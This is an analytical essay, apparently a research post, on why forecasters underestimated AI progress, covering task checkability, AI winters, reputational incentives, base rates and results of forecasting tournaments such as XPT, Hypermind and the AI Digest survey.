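SWE-bench had both training data and automatically checkable rewards, yet the forecast for it was too high, partly because some of its tests were faulty. By late 2024 everyone could also see that AI was improving quickly at programming. Data and checking might explain where progress was fast, but whether forecasters underestimated that progress also depends on what they already expected. The ratings in the table are weak evidence because they were made after the results came out, and a different rater might change several of them.

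The claim about prestige is harder to test. The forecasts are equally consistent with people ranking tasks by prestige and with people ranking them by how hard they find them, and none of the surveys measured how prestigious participants thought each task was.

### Checkable and uncheckable tasks compared

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared progress on nine existing benchmarks, measuring tasks by how long they take people. In mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. At a four-month doubling time, a 50-fold gap is a delay of just under two years. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

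This does not settle whether checkable tasks improve faster, because nearly all the benchmarks were easy to score. Computer use was too, yet it was far behind, and on one computer-use benchmark the developers attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Even among checkable tasks, gains vary widely. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that between 2024 and early 2026 the best scores rose from 15% to 93% on Cybench and from 17% to about 65% on MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. The odds of success grew 75-fold on the first and ninefold on the second. Slower checks may partly explain the gap, since testing an idea in machine learning often means training a model.

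AI has also improved quickly at some tasks without an answer key. Wiblin describes GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work in 44 occupations. In September 2025 the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time, and by July 2026 graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's in under 5% of cases. The later graders were AI models, which may favour AI writing, and the tasks were well specified. AI did less well at running a real business. A system in charge of a café in Stockholm hired staff and arranged the electricity supply, but it invented a floor plan, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin concludes that no existing evaluation shows whether the gap in AI performance between clean and messy tasks is growing or shrinking.

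A small experiment suggests that pass-or-fail judgements can hide progress on messy tasks. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models could reproduce an experiment on debate between AI systems, and marked each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so bad that an automatic check could hardly have separated better from worse, so a task can look uncheckable partly because the models are weak. However, this was only one coding task, and someone still had to write the requirements.

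Robots learning physical manipulation had no source of training data comparable to the web. Practice was also slow and labour-intensive, because a robot learning to fold a shirt needs real time for each attempt and someone to unfold the shirt afterwards. The data shortage has begun to ease. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, reports that one team converted about 1,900 hours of first-person human video into more than 18,000 hours of robot training data, and that one company used over a million hours of video.

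### Very large software tasks

Evidence that easy checking matters came in early 2026, when Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that public models could succeed half the time on software engineering tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. The estimate applied only to tasks that were easy to check and required few new ideas, and the tasks models could complete with 90% reliability were much shorter. In each of two trial projects, the models did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work after one to two hours of instruction writing, but the code quality was low.

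The estimated 50% horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, while Redwood's researcher had expected it to be only about four times longer. He had accounted for how much checks help during training, but underestimated how much they help while the model works. A model can write its own tests, run them and keep fixing whatever fails, so an early mistake rarely ruins the project. He thinks this matters more than the help checks give in training. He estimates that models are furthest ahead on tasks they can check themselves, followed by tasks only developers can check and then tasks that are hard for anyone to check, and that the first gap is much larger than the second.

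Even on an AI research task that was easy to check, the models made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

These estimates come from one researcher, who did not disclose the projects, but a public benchmark supports them. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from the model, so memorising the visible outputs is not enough. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, work that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

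Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but no model could rebuild the most complex programs. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes the benchmark developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Models had probably seen some of the original code in training. They still rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others that they had apparently memorised.

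### Whether anyone said so in advance

Part of the explanation dates back to 1988, when Moravec wrote that it is easier to make computers do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. In a 2024 revision of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data looked most promising where outputs were easy to verify, as in mathematics, programming and games. They pointed to AlphaZero, which had learned board games in 2017 by playing against itself. They named the right subjects three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, but they didn't predict scores or dates.

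Wei published his law after reasoning models had already succeeded, so it explains the forecasting misses of 2022 only in hindsight, and it explains them poorly. But it fits later results better, including the large software projects and many of the mathematical proofs of 2026, which it fits well.

Some people who believed this explanation still underestimated progress. In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy called verifiability the most predictive feature of a task and listed programming among the tasks that should progress rapidly. A month earlier, Wiblin recalls, Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as "slop" and expected them to take another decade to work. He reversed that view in December, after trying new coding agents. Redwood's researcher also had the right explanation but underestimated its effect fivefold.

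### Rating a target before forecasting it

A forecaster can rate each task on how much relevant human work exists in usable form, how easily a developer can check an attempt, and whether the model can check its own progress. Commercial interest is worth rating separately, because companies have worked harder on programming than on any other skill. These ratings help the forecaster choose a growth rate. If the time horizon starts at one hour, it might double every four months on tasks that resemble programming and reach eight hours in a year. On tasks that resemble driving, it might double every 20 months and reach only about an hour and a half in the same period.

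To test the explanation properly, several people would have to independently rate a long list of forecasting targets, before the results were known, on how much training data is available and how easily answers can be checked automatically. If progress on the highly rated targets exceeds the forecasts more often than progress on the others, forecasters have been neglecting these two factors. If progress on those targets is faster but doesn't exceed the forecasts more often, forecasters have already taken both factors into account.

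When a task is rated easy to check automatically, the check is also more likely to overstate what the model can do. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, METR found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be good enough to merge into the real project. Forecasters should therefore give one probability that a model's code will pass the tests and a lower one that the project's maintainers would accept it.

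## Memory of AI winters and the cost of seeming to hype

Even a forecaster who knew which tasks suited AI might have hesitated to predict fast progress, because the field has a history of bold predictions that failed. Funding fell after two periods of high hopes, and researchers call these downturns *AI winters*. Memory of them could have lowered later forecasts either by making researchers sincerely expect less or by making them keep high expectations to themselves. Researchers who were keeping quiet should have given higher and, as things turned out, more accurate forecasts anonymously than in public, while those who sincerely expected less should have given equally low forecasts in both settings.

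### The two winters

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Another founder, Marvin Minsky, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in a report for the British government, which then stopped funding AI research at all but two universities. The American defence research agency cut its funding at about the same time. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that historians disagree about how severe this first winter was, and that one dates the start of a boom to 1975.

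The boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Many of the companies then failed, and the second AI winter began. Muehlhauser concludes that this boom had little to do with human-level AI.

He also found that people exaggerate the early optimism. In 1960 Simon made the much-quoted claim that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but he also explained which jobs people would keep. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising human-level AI in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Most early papers gave no date, and sceptics had less reason than enthusiasts to publish one. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32%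 in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. People who became cautious because of the famous failures were relying on an unrepresentative sample of early forecasts.

### Changed minds

Some researchers did change their minds. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines far beyond human intelligence would arrive in 1978. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. This was before the first AI winter, so slow progress, rather than lost funding, must have persuaded him.

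Roger Schank of Yale described a similar change at a 1984 panel, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. A colleague once told him he was promising too much, and he answered that he could do it all in ten years. Ten years later he had not done it, and he thought fifty might not be enough.

Past failures can also make people distrust a whole type of argument. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people who expect slow change have a ready explanation for why others disagree, which is that someone always predicts a great acceleration and is always wrong. They may see no mistake in a plausible argument for fast progress and still reject it because similar arguments failed before. This is a reasonable way to treat arguments in general, but it makes people slow to notice when one is right. Cotra thinks that people who expect fast progress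 similarly dismiss each proposed obstacle because others have proposed so many.

### Norms against bold claims

There is also good evidence that bold claims were harmful. Drew McDermott opened the 1984 panel by describing a worst case in which companies lost interest, funding disappeared and everybody hurriedly renamed their projects to avoid mentioning AI. He thought this unlikely, and wanted researchers to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". But he worried that public expectations were too high, so he was not asking anyone to hide a belief that human-level AI was near.

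The norm affected what people worked on as well as what they said. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) describes a major shift in the field from programs with general abilities to specialised ones. Nilsson also complains that concern for respectability had "a stultifying effect" on some researchers, who avoided the goal of human-level intelligence (in a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014, quoted on Santilli's website).

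Shane Legg, whom TIME credits with helping to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" in the 2000s, met this attitude in person. In the podcast series *DeepMind* (2022), he recalls that ten to twelve years earlier people in the field considered the idea "lunatic fringe", and that several had rolled their eyes and walked away from him. Some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. His account shows that researchers who spoke up about the idea risked being dismissed, but the people who walked away seem to have thought it was silly rather than privately believed in it.

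A norm like this can lower forecasts even if nobody hides their views. If respectable people don't discuss a question, few will think about it carefully or collect evidence on it. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts on the arrival of human-level AI between 1972 and 2005. About 18 of the 67 people surveyed in 1972 expected it within 20 years, yet a later search found only three predictions published by individuals from 1971 to 1992. Those who published no prediction may have changed their minds or kept quiet, but nobody repeated the survey, so there is no way to tell which.

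### What people said in private

The best evidence of private views comes from replies to a post by Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In one reply, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, revealed the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight participants each drew a probability curve for the arrival of human-level AI, without seeing the others' curves. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, and the middle of these is 2034. That is 27 years earlier than the 2061 estimate from AI researchers in Grace's 2016 survey, and 18 years earlier than Cotra's public median of 2052.

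The exercise shows that some people privately expected human-level AI much earlier than the dates in the best-known public forecasts. It does not show that AI researchers in general did, since the institute employed people to think about the distant future. Ord also released the dates eight years later, when 2034 looked like a good guess, and people are less likely to publish old private forecasts that look foolish. Private forecasts could also be too early. The philosopher William MacAskill recalls in the same discussion that a couple of leading AI safety researchers were arguing in 2017 that human-level AI would arrive within five years.

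In the longer LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter recalls a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took early dates for advanced AI seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that others would see AI's importance but not its dangers, and would join in building it. By this account, they hid their high expectations for safety reasons, not to avoid embarrassment. The commenter is anonymous, was recalling the talk seven years later, and doesn't say what the dates were.

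Grace's survey is the better guide to the field as a whole. It covered hundreds of researchers and did not attach their names to their answers, so giving an early date posed little risk to their reputations. Their median date was still 2061. Testing this properly would require public and anonymous forecasts from the same people, but there is no sign in the survey that most researchers privately expected much faster progress than they said in public.

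### Social pressure and Cotra's forecast

Yudkowsky's post was about Open Philanthropy, which paid for Cotra's 2020 report. He argued that the organization's staff had sincerely reached dates that were too late, because they underestimated how hard it is to keep "what plays well with our funders and friends" from influencing their beliefs. On his account, if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted some other number until the date looked respectable again.

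Her method allowed for that. According to the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo built on her framework but reached a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030. One critic there asks why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and then choose parameters to fit it.

Among the report's defenders, Owen Cotton-Barratt saw it as an honest attempt to open its reasoning to criticism. MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the report forecast. If so, wanting to agree with her friends would have drawn Cotra towards an earlier date, though wanting to look respectable to outsiders could still have drawn her towards a later one. In the LessWrong discussion, a former member of a research group that Open Philanthropy funded recalls that the funder's staff refused to tell him what they believed,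 so that grantees would not copy them. Other defenders point out that Open Philanthropy had said publicly in 2016 that there was more than a 10% chance of such AI by 2036, and had given this as a reason for its funding.

Matthew Barnett disputes that Cotra's date was wrong. She was forecasting AI that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, a far stricter standard than matching human professionals, and he still expects such AI around 2045. This difference in definitions may also explain some of the gap between her date and those in Ord's exercise.

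In estimating algorithmic progress, she said openly that she had lowered the rate her main source implied, and Astral Codex Ten quotes her as expecting some readers to adjust it in the other direction. Even if social pressure caused the whole adjustment, it would explain only about six of the 14 years that her low rate added to her forecast. The rest comes from the poor evidence available in 2020.

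Pressure could have affected her other choices, such as the weights she gave to the biological anchors, but nobody can measure that from the report. She moved her median to 2040 in 2022, when opinion about AI was moving the same way, which fits the accusation. But she made that change before the largest shift in opinion, which came after ChatGPT. Social pressure is therefore a possible explanation, but little independent evidence supports it.

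### Forecasters with no reputation to protect

The explanations predict different patterns in public and anonymous forecasts.

| Explanation | Public statements | Anonymous or scored forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere caution | too low | too low |
| Concealed optimism | too low | about right |
| Promotion | too high | lower than the public ones |

The record fits sincere caution much better than concealment. The Hypermind participants had no reputation in AI to protect and earned money only by being accurate, yet their forecasts for MATH and MMLU were far too low. So were those of the XPT superforecasters. Experts' forecasts were also too low when given anonymously, which counts against the possibility that these forecasters were misled by experts who understated their views in public. In Grace's 2022 survey, experts even gave future dates for some things AI had already done, though the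 right answer would not have put their reputations at risk.

Paid superforecasters forecast training costs far below what Cotra had assumed in her report for Open Philanthropy. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would have gone much higher, so a LessWrong commenter's suggestion that they may tell a funder what it wants to hear is unlikely to be right.

Steinhardt's experience weakly supports the idea that researchers concealed how much progress they expected. He had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind crowd did, but a year later he found that experts had done better than the superforecasters in the XPT. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were formal and carried small rewards. This difference would arise if researchers talked down progress in front of colleagues but not on a form. However,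 Steinhardt suggested that the experts had made more effort, or that those willing to record a forecast were better than average. Most of the experts had also seen Minerva's result by then.

There is some direct testimony that the superforecasters' caution was sincere. One superforecaster who took part in the XPT wrote afterwards that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. That may help explain why they were more sceptical than the domain experts, who had more technical evidence to set against the history.

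The memory of AI winters cannot explain which forecasts were too low. A general belief that AI disappoints should have lowered expectations for robots and vision at least as much as for language and mathematics, but it did not. Also, few people forecasting in 2021 could have personally remembered a winter, since a 35-year-old researcher was a small child when the second one began.

### The incentive to promise more

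Researchers can benefit from exaggeration as well as from caution. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, told *Fortune* magazine that when funding was scarce, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Companies that need investors and staff have the same reason to promise a lot, whereas academics who need the respect of colleagues in other fields have reason to be cautious.

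Both can believe exactly the same thing. Suppose two people each think there is a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2032, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060. Each states a single date in public. For every year that the date turns out too early they suffer a cost *a*, and for every year that it turns out too late they suffer a cost *b*. The date *q* that minimises the expected cost satisfies

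*P*(AI arrives by *q*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A professor and a company founder can hold the same beliefs about AI progress and still publish forecasts 28 years apart. A professor who minds predicting too early a date three times as much as predicting too late a date should say 2060, while a founder with the opposite preference should say 2032.

The gap is large because both are very uncertain. If their 25th and 75th percentiles were only a year apart, the same incentives would move their stated dates by less than a year. Reputation should therefore distort predictions of human-level AI much more than forecasts of next year's benchmark score, at least among people who recognize that the score is uncertain. This is another reason to doubt that reputation caused much of the forecasting error on MATH.

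Bold public forecasts can also overstate what the speaker expects. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York, mostly venture capitalists and technologists. Seven or eight of the ten members agreed that AI able to do everything humans can do would probably arrive by 2030. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra asked some of them how both could be true, they retreated to a much weaker definition of the AI they had just predicted.

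### Getting at what people believe

A good scoring rule rewards people for stating their real probabilities. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30%, and 0.25 for saying 10% to look cautious. But prizes as small as Hypermind's are unlikely to persuade a researcher to risk looking foolish in front of colleagues, so scoring works best when the forecasts are also anonymous. The organisers can fix a publication date in advance to prevent people from releasing only the private forecasts that turned out well.

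Public statements still contain some information, but readers should give less weight to an academic's distant date and to a founder's early one. Readers cannot correct these dates by a fixed number of years, because nobody has measured how far academics or founders shift their public forecasts from what they believe.

An experiment could measure how much the fear of seeming to hype affects forecasts by asking researchers to predict the same benchmarks and long-range milestones, randomly assigning some to answer under their own names and the rest anonymously. If academics are hiding higher expectations, the anonymous group should predict faster progress, whereas if their caution is sincere, the two groups should give about the same answers. Among company employees, who have reasons to promote the technology, the anonymous group might well predict slower progress.

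## Base rates, narrow ranges and thin knowledge of the field

Anonymous forecasters with no reputation in AI to protect still underestimated its progress. They may have had no strong belief about AI and applied habits that serve them well on other subjects. One is starting from a *status-quo base rate*, meaning how often similar things have changed in the past. Another is giving *narrow ranges*, so that far more than 10% of results fall outside their 90% intervals. A third is forecasting with *thin knowledge*, unaware of results that are already public.

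A forecaster who relies on the status quo sets the median too close to the current value. A range can be too narrow whether or not the median is accurate. Limited knowledge of the field is the easiest of the three faults to detect, because the forecast should improve once someone tells the forecaster about recent developments.

### Why the status quo is usually a good guide

Geopolitical tournaments often ask whether something dramatic, such as a coup or a war, will happen soon, and usually it doesn't. Suppose that five of 100 events occur within the year. A forecaster who gives each a 5% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.048, where lower is better. One who reads alarming news reports and gives each a 30% chance gets 0.11. Superforecasters are selected for their accuracy on questions like these, so many of them resist dramatic stories.

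This resistance can improve a forecaster's track record more than it should. Sempere (2023) notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that when an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, forecasters who say 2% can end up with a worse record than those who say almost 0%. Such an event takes 50 years to occur on average, and there is an 82% chance that it won't happen within ten years, in which case the lower forecast scores better. Sempere also suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a long period of comparative technological stagnation.

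Forecasting from base rates fails on a fast trend because the forecaster counts how often a level has been reached and ignores how fast the record is rising. If a record score starts at 10% and rises two points a month, it reaches 50% after 20 months. The past frequency of reaching 50% is zero until that month, even though the score has risen at a constant rate throughout.

A base-rate forecast depends heavily on the *reference class*, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. For MATH in August 2021, a forecast based on the benchmark's own history would have been about 7%, while one based on LAMBADA's first year would have been about 47%.

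The Olympiad forecast gives a rough test of whether the status quo alone explains the XPT superforecasters' low numbers. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It treats every underlying frequency as equally likely beforehand. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

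There had been 63 Olympiads by the end of 2022, and three more would take place by July 2025. Even if every contest since 1959 counts as a failed attempt by AI, which is a harsh assumption, the rule gives a 3/67 chance of success, or 4.5%. Counting only the last five contests gives 33%. The superforecasters said 2.3%. They were more pessimistic than the status quo alone would explain, probably because they believed that Olympiad problems in particular were far beyond AI.

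### The limit on Hypermind's ranges

Hypermind's cap on the width of forecasters' ranges partly caused the clearest case of narrow ranges. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record who took part in the 2021 contest, complained in his notes on MMLU that the cap was too low. After the results came out, he put a 40% chance on his 90% interval having contained the MMLU result if there had been no cap. He thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval.

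The cap mattered much less on MATH. Lifland had not used the full width available to him, although he would have given more weight to high scores if Hypermind had let him combine several scenarios in one forecast. He was 90% sure that the actual score would still have been above his 95th percentile. His view may not be typical, because he had expected slower progress than the crowd on both benchmarks. Still, it suggests that a better interface could have fixed the MMLU forecast but not the MATH one.

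Hypermind's design may also have pulled the medians down. A participant in both Hypermind and the XPT, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, recalled that the site plotted the current record next to each question, and suspected that this anchored people who knew little about the subject. Forecasting contests can also lose some of their best-informed participants. The same commenter stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score months before the public did.

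Samotsvety's skilled forecasters, working without a cap, gave about a 25% chance that the MATH record would pass 50% by 2026. If that chance was spread evenly over the years, it was roughly 6% for any single year, and lower for the first year if the group expected progress to build up gradually. On the even spread, the June 2022 result had about a one-in-16 chance. That is a bad miss, but much smaller than Hypermind's. However, this is a single forecast, and Steinhardt picked the group partly for its interest in AI.

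### Who had heard about Minerva

The XPT superforecasters first gave 55% as their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024. That allowed for nearly an eightfold rise, a fairly wide range for someone who believed the record was 7%, but it was far too low for someone who knew about Minerva. Their error therefore came mostly from thin knowledge of the field. Many participants could have known about Minerva, because Google published the result on 30 June and the median first-stage forecast dates from July. Steinhardt accepts that some may have run out of time, but thinks the superforecasters also had poor intuitions, since they had left so little room for a jump as large as Minerva's.

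News did change the forecasts. By the final stage, at least one written rationale cited Steinhardt's review of the first Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Hypermind's participants were slower to respond. Steinhardt wrote in July 2022 that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. When the question closed a month later, the forecast was still much too low.

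### Steinhardt's ranking

In 2023 Steinhardt ranked the groups that had forecast MATH and MMLU. He put the Metaculus crowd and himself about level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind. The XPT had asked about 2024 results, which were not yet known, so he judged its participants against a Metaculus forecast from August 2023. He used that forecast to calculate the probability that the 2024 result would exceed each group's 95th percentile, which should be about 5% if the group's range was sound.

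| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | no forecast for 2024 |

Steinhardt and the experts had almost the same median forecasts for MATH, 80.7% and 80%, so comparing them isolates the effect of range width. His 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, a difference that halved the estimated chance of a miss. He credits practice for his wider range and says that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be. The superforecasters' range, measured from the median to the 95th percentile, was wider than the experts', but they did worse because their medians were too low.

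The standard used to judge the forecasts was itself a forecast, and it seems to have been too harsh. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported the probabilities that the two XPT groups had given to the actual outcomes, and all were above 5%. If these are the chances of a score at least that high, both results fell inside the superforecasters' final 90% intervals, though close to the top. The experts' probabilities were higher, which supports Steinhardt's ranking of the two groups.

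Well-informed forecasters did not always underestimate progress. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* records a median forecast of 76.3% for June 2023, with the middle half of the distribution between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, so the top-ranked crowd had guessed slightly too high.

### Inside the XPT

Participants' accounts suggest that few people on either side of the tournament knew much about machine learning. McCluskey (2023), who took part as a superforecaster, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in the subject. He thought he knew as much about the risks of AI as any expert he dealt with, though he saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants. Another participant, who was more sceptical about AI risk, found that most of the people who were worried about it understood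 machine learning only superficially. A biology expert admitted to copying everyone else's numbers on the AI questions.

Forecasters also varied in how much effort they made. One person whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster denied being one, and said that only about a third of the group joined the discussion. Another recalled forecasters giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent. These are recollections from a handful of volunteers, some of whom disliked the tournament's conclusions. The organisers may also have removed the worst answers before analysing the data.

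Low pay is not a good explanation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 222*, which invited readers to apply, participants would spend about three hours a week for a few months and receive $2,000 to $10,000. Over four months, that is about 50 hours at a minimum of roughly $40 an hour. But McCluskey counts 59 questions, so anyone who tried to answer them all would have had less than an hour for each, including time spent reading other people's arguments. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, and felt that discussion had stopped being useful after a couple of weeks.

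The mix of participants also varied by question. The question about the largest amount of compute used in an AI experiment was optional for most participants, and McCluskey reports that 33 superforecasters, two experts on AI and five experts on other subjects answered it. He suspects the experts felt mild pressure because they were outnumbered. Karger and colleagues found that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts of existential risks. On the cost of the largest AI experiment, however, McCluskey says the experts cut their forecast, apparently for 2030, from $10 billion to $180 million. By July 2026 the most expensive training run had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the discussion seems to have made their forecast worse.

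Superforecasters also hold very different views about AI. Sempere, who belongs to Samotsvety, says its members are relatively confident that AI will transform the world, and that the superforecasters selected by the Forecasting Research Institute are less so. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guesses that Samotsvety had spent longer on the subject and had more technical expertise. If so, what looks like a failing of superforecasters as a class is partly due to which ones the organisers recruited.

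### Whether knowing the field helped

The main evidence against thin knowledge as an explanation is that experts were no more accurate overall than other participants, even in their own fields. Across the 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate XPT groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. General skill and effort mattered far more. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

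But an average over 38 questions can hide an advantage on the four about AI. On those four, the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to what actually happened as the superforecasters did. Expertise may help little when a quantity hardly changes, since anyone can look up its current value, and more when it is changing fast. That would explain both results, but so would the experts being more inclined to expect change, as their climate forecasts suggest. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the overall scores.

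The AI Digest survey is slightly more useful. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% of the participants said they had professional or academic experience of AI, though most were fairly junior. Nobody asked a group of generalists the same questions, and by late 2024 everyone had seen several years of fast progress. The survey therefore shows only that informed people can forecast most benchmarks well and still miss badly on Cybench and revenue.

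### What wider ranges would have done for MATH

Minerva scored 50.3%, while the Hypermind crowd's median forecast was 12.7%, so the odds of a correct answer were about seven times what the median implied. A 90% interval centred on that median on the odds scale would have to run from 2% to 50% to put the result at its 95th percentile.

That range would have barely contained the result, but it is a strange forecast. A bell-shaped distribution of that width puts 28% of its probability below the existing record of 6.9%, and a record cannot fall. On the video benchmark, where the median was 73%, a range of the same width would run from 28% to 95%, which is almost uninformative. Widening the range would also leave the median for MATH at 12.7%.

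A more sensible fix is to add a second scenario. The forecaster could keep the crowd's distribution but give a 15% chance that a large company makes a serious attempt at the benchmark, in which case any score from 20% to 70% is equally likely. The chance of a score of at least 50.3% is then 15% × 19.7/50, or about 6%, plus whatever the original distribution gave it. That score falls just inside the 95th percentile, and the median rises by only a point or two.

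A wider range could have made the actual MATH result unlikely rather than nearly impossible under the forecast, but it could not have made the central estimate accurate. Forecasters would also need some knowledge of the field, such as how few teams had yet tried MATH, to justify adding the second scenario to MATH and not to the video benchmark.

### Recruiting, briefing and eliciting

Organisers who recruit forecasters only on their geopolitical records will tend to get people who are good at expecting little to happen. They could also look for good scores on quantities that move steadily, such as prices or benchmark records, and make sure that enough people who follow the subject answer each question, since two AI experts among 40 respondents is too few.

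A short briefing is an easy way to remedy forecasters' thin knowledge of the field. For a benchmark, it should give the current record and its date, the history of records on similar tests, and any capable models that nobody has yet tested. The organisers need to update it until the question closes, because a single paper made the first-stage XPT forecasts obsolete. Showing past rates of change alongside the current value should make forecasters less inclined to assume that little will change, although an enthusiastic history could lead them to expect too much change.

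The form for entering forecasts should allow several scenarios and ranges of any width. Organisers can also ask for the 95th percentile before the median, for example by asking what the score would be if a well-funded laboratory made the benchmark a priority. Forecasters learn how wide to make their ranges mainly by seeing results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Questions with deadlines a few months away would provide results sooner.

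Each forecaster could write down the best existing result they know of. If the XPT had required this, analysts could separate the superforecasters who had never heard of Minerva from those who had heard of it and still expected less than 55%.

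## How forecasts built to avoid these errors have done

By late 2024, people who followed AI closely knew about most of the errors described so far, and some tried to correct for them in new forecasts. If an explanation is right, forecasters who corrected for it should have done better than those who didn't. Nobody has tested this by randomly assigning forecasters to groups and asking them the same questions, so we can only compare different people who answered mostly different questions.

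### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest recruited the 421 participants in its survey mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 80% of those with professional or academic experience of AI had five years or less. Half of the participants expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Few of them were likely to neglect exponential growth or dismiss recent progress as hype.

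Their median benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021:

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code the AI starts with and 1 is a baseline set by human experts.

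The two closest forecasts look more accurate than they were. The FrontierMath median combines forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3, which were mostly far too low, with later ones that were mostly somewhat too high. The RE-Bench result comes from testing only Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, which would make the forecast too low. Some participants also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest average that the survey's own notes implied was possible.

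The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, even though Epoch AI thought participants' arguments for a high score were broadly right. Participants argued that reasoning models suited programming, that companies were training models to do well on this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Forecasters who know that past forecasts were too low can easily overcorrect.

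Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate than the others, who scored slightly better by a margin that was not statistically significant. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting very fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. That is a strong result, though the group gives ranks only for staff who agreed to be named. Relative to other participants, all three did worst on a question where they had predicted too much progress. They may have done well because they knew the field and took care, rather than because they expected fast progress.

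### An expert panel a year later

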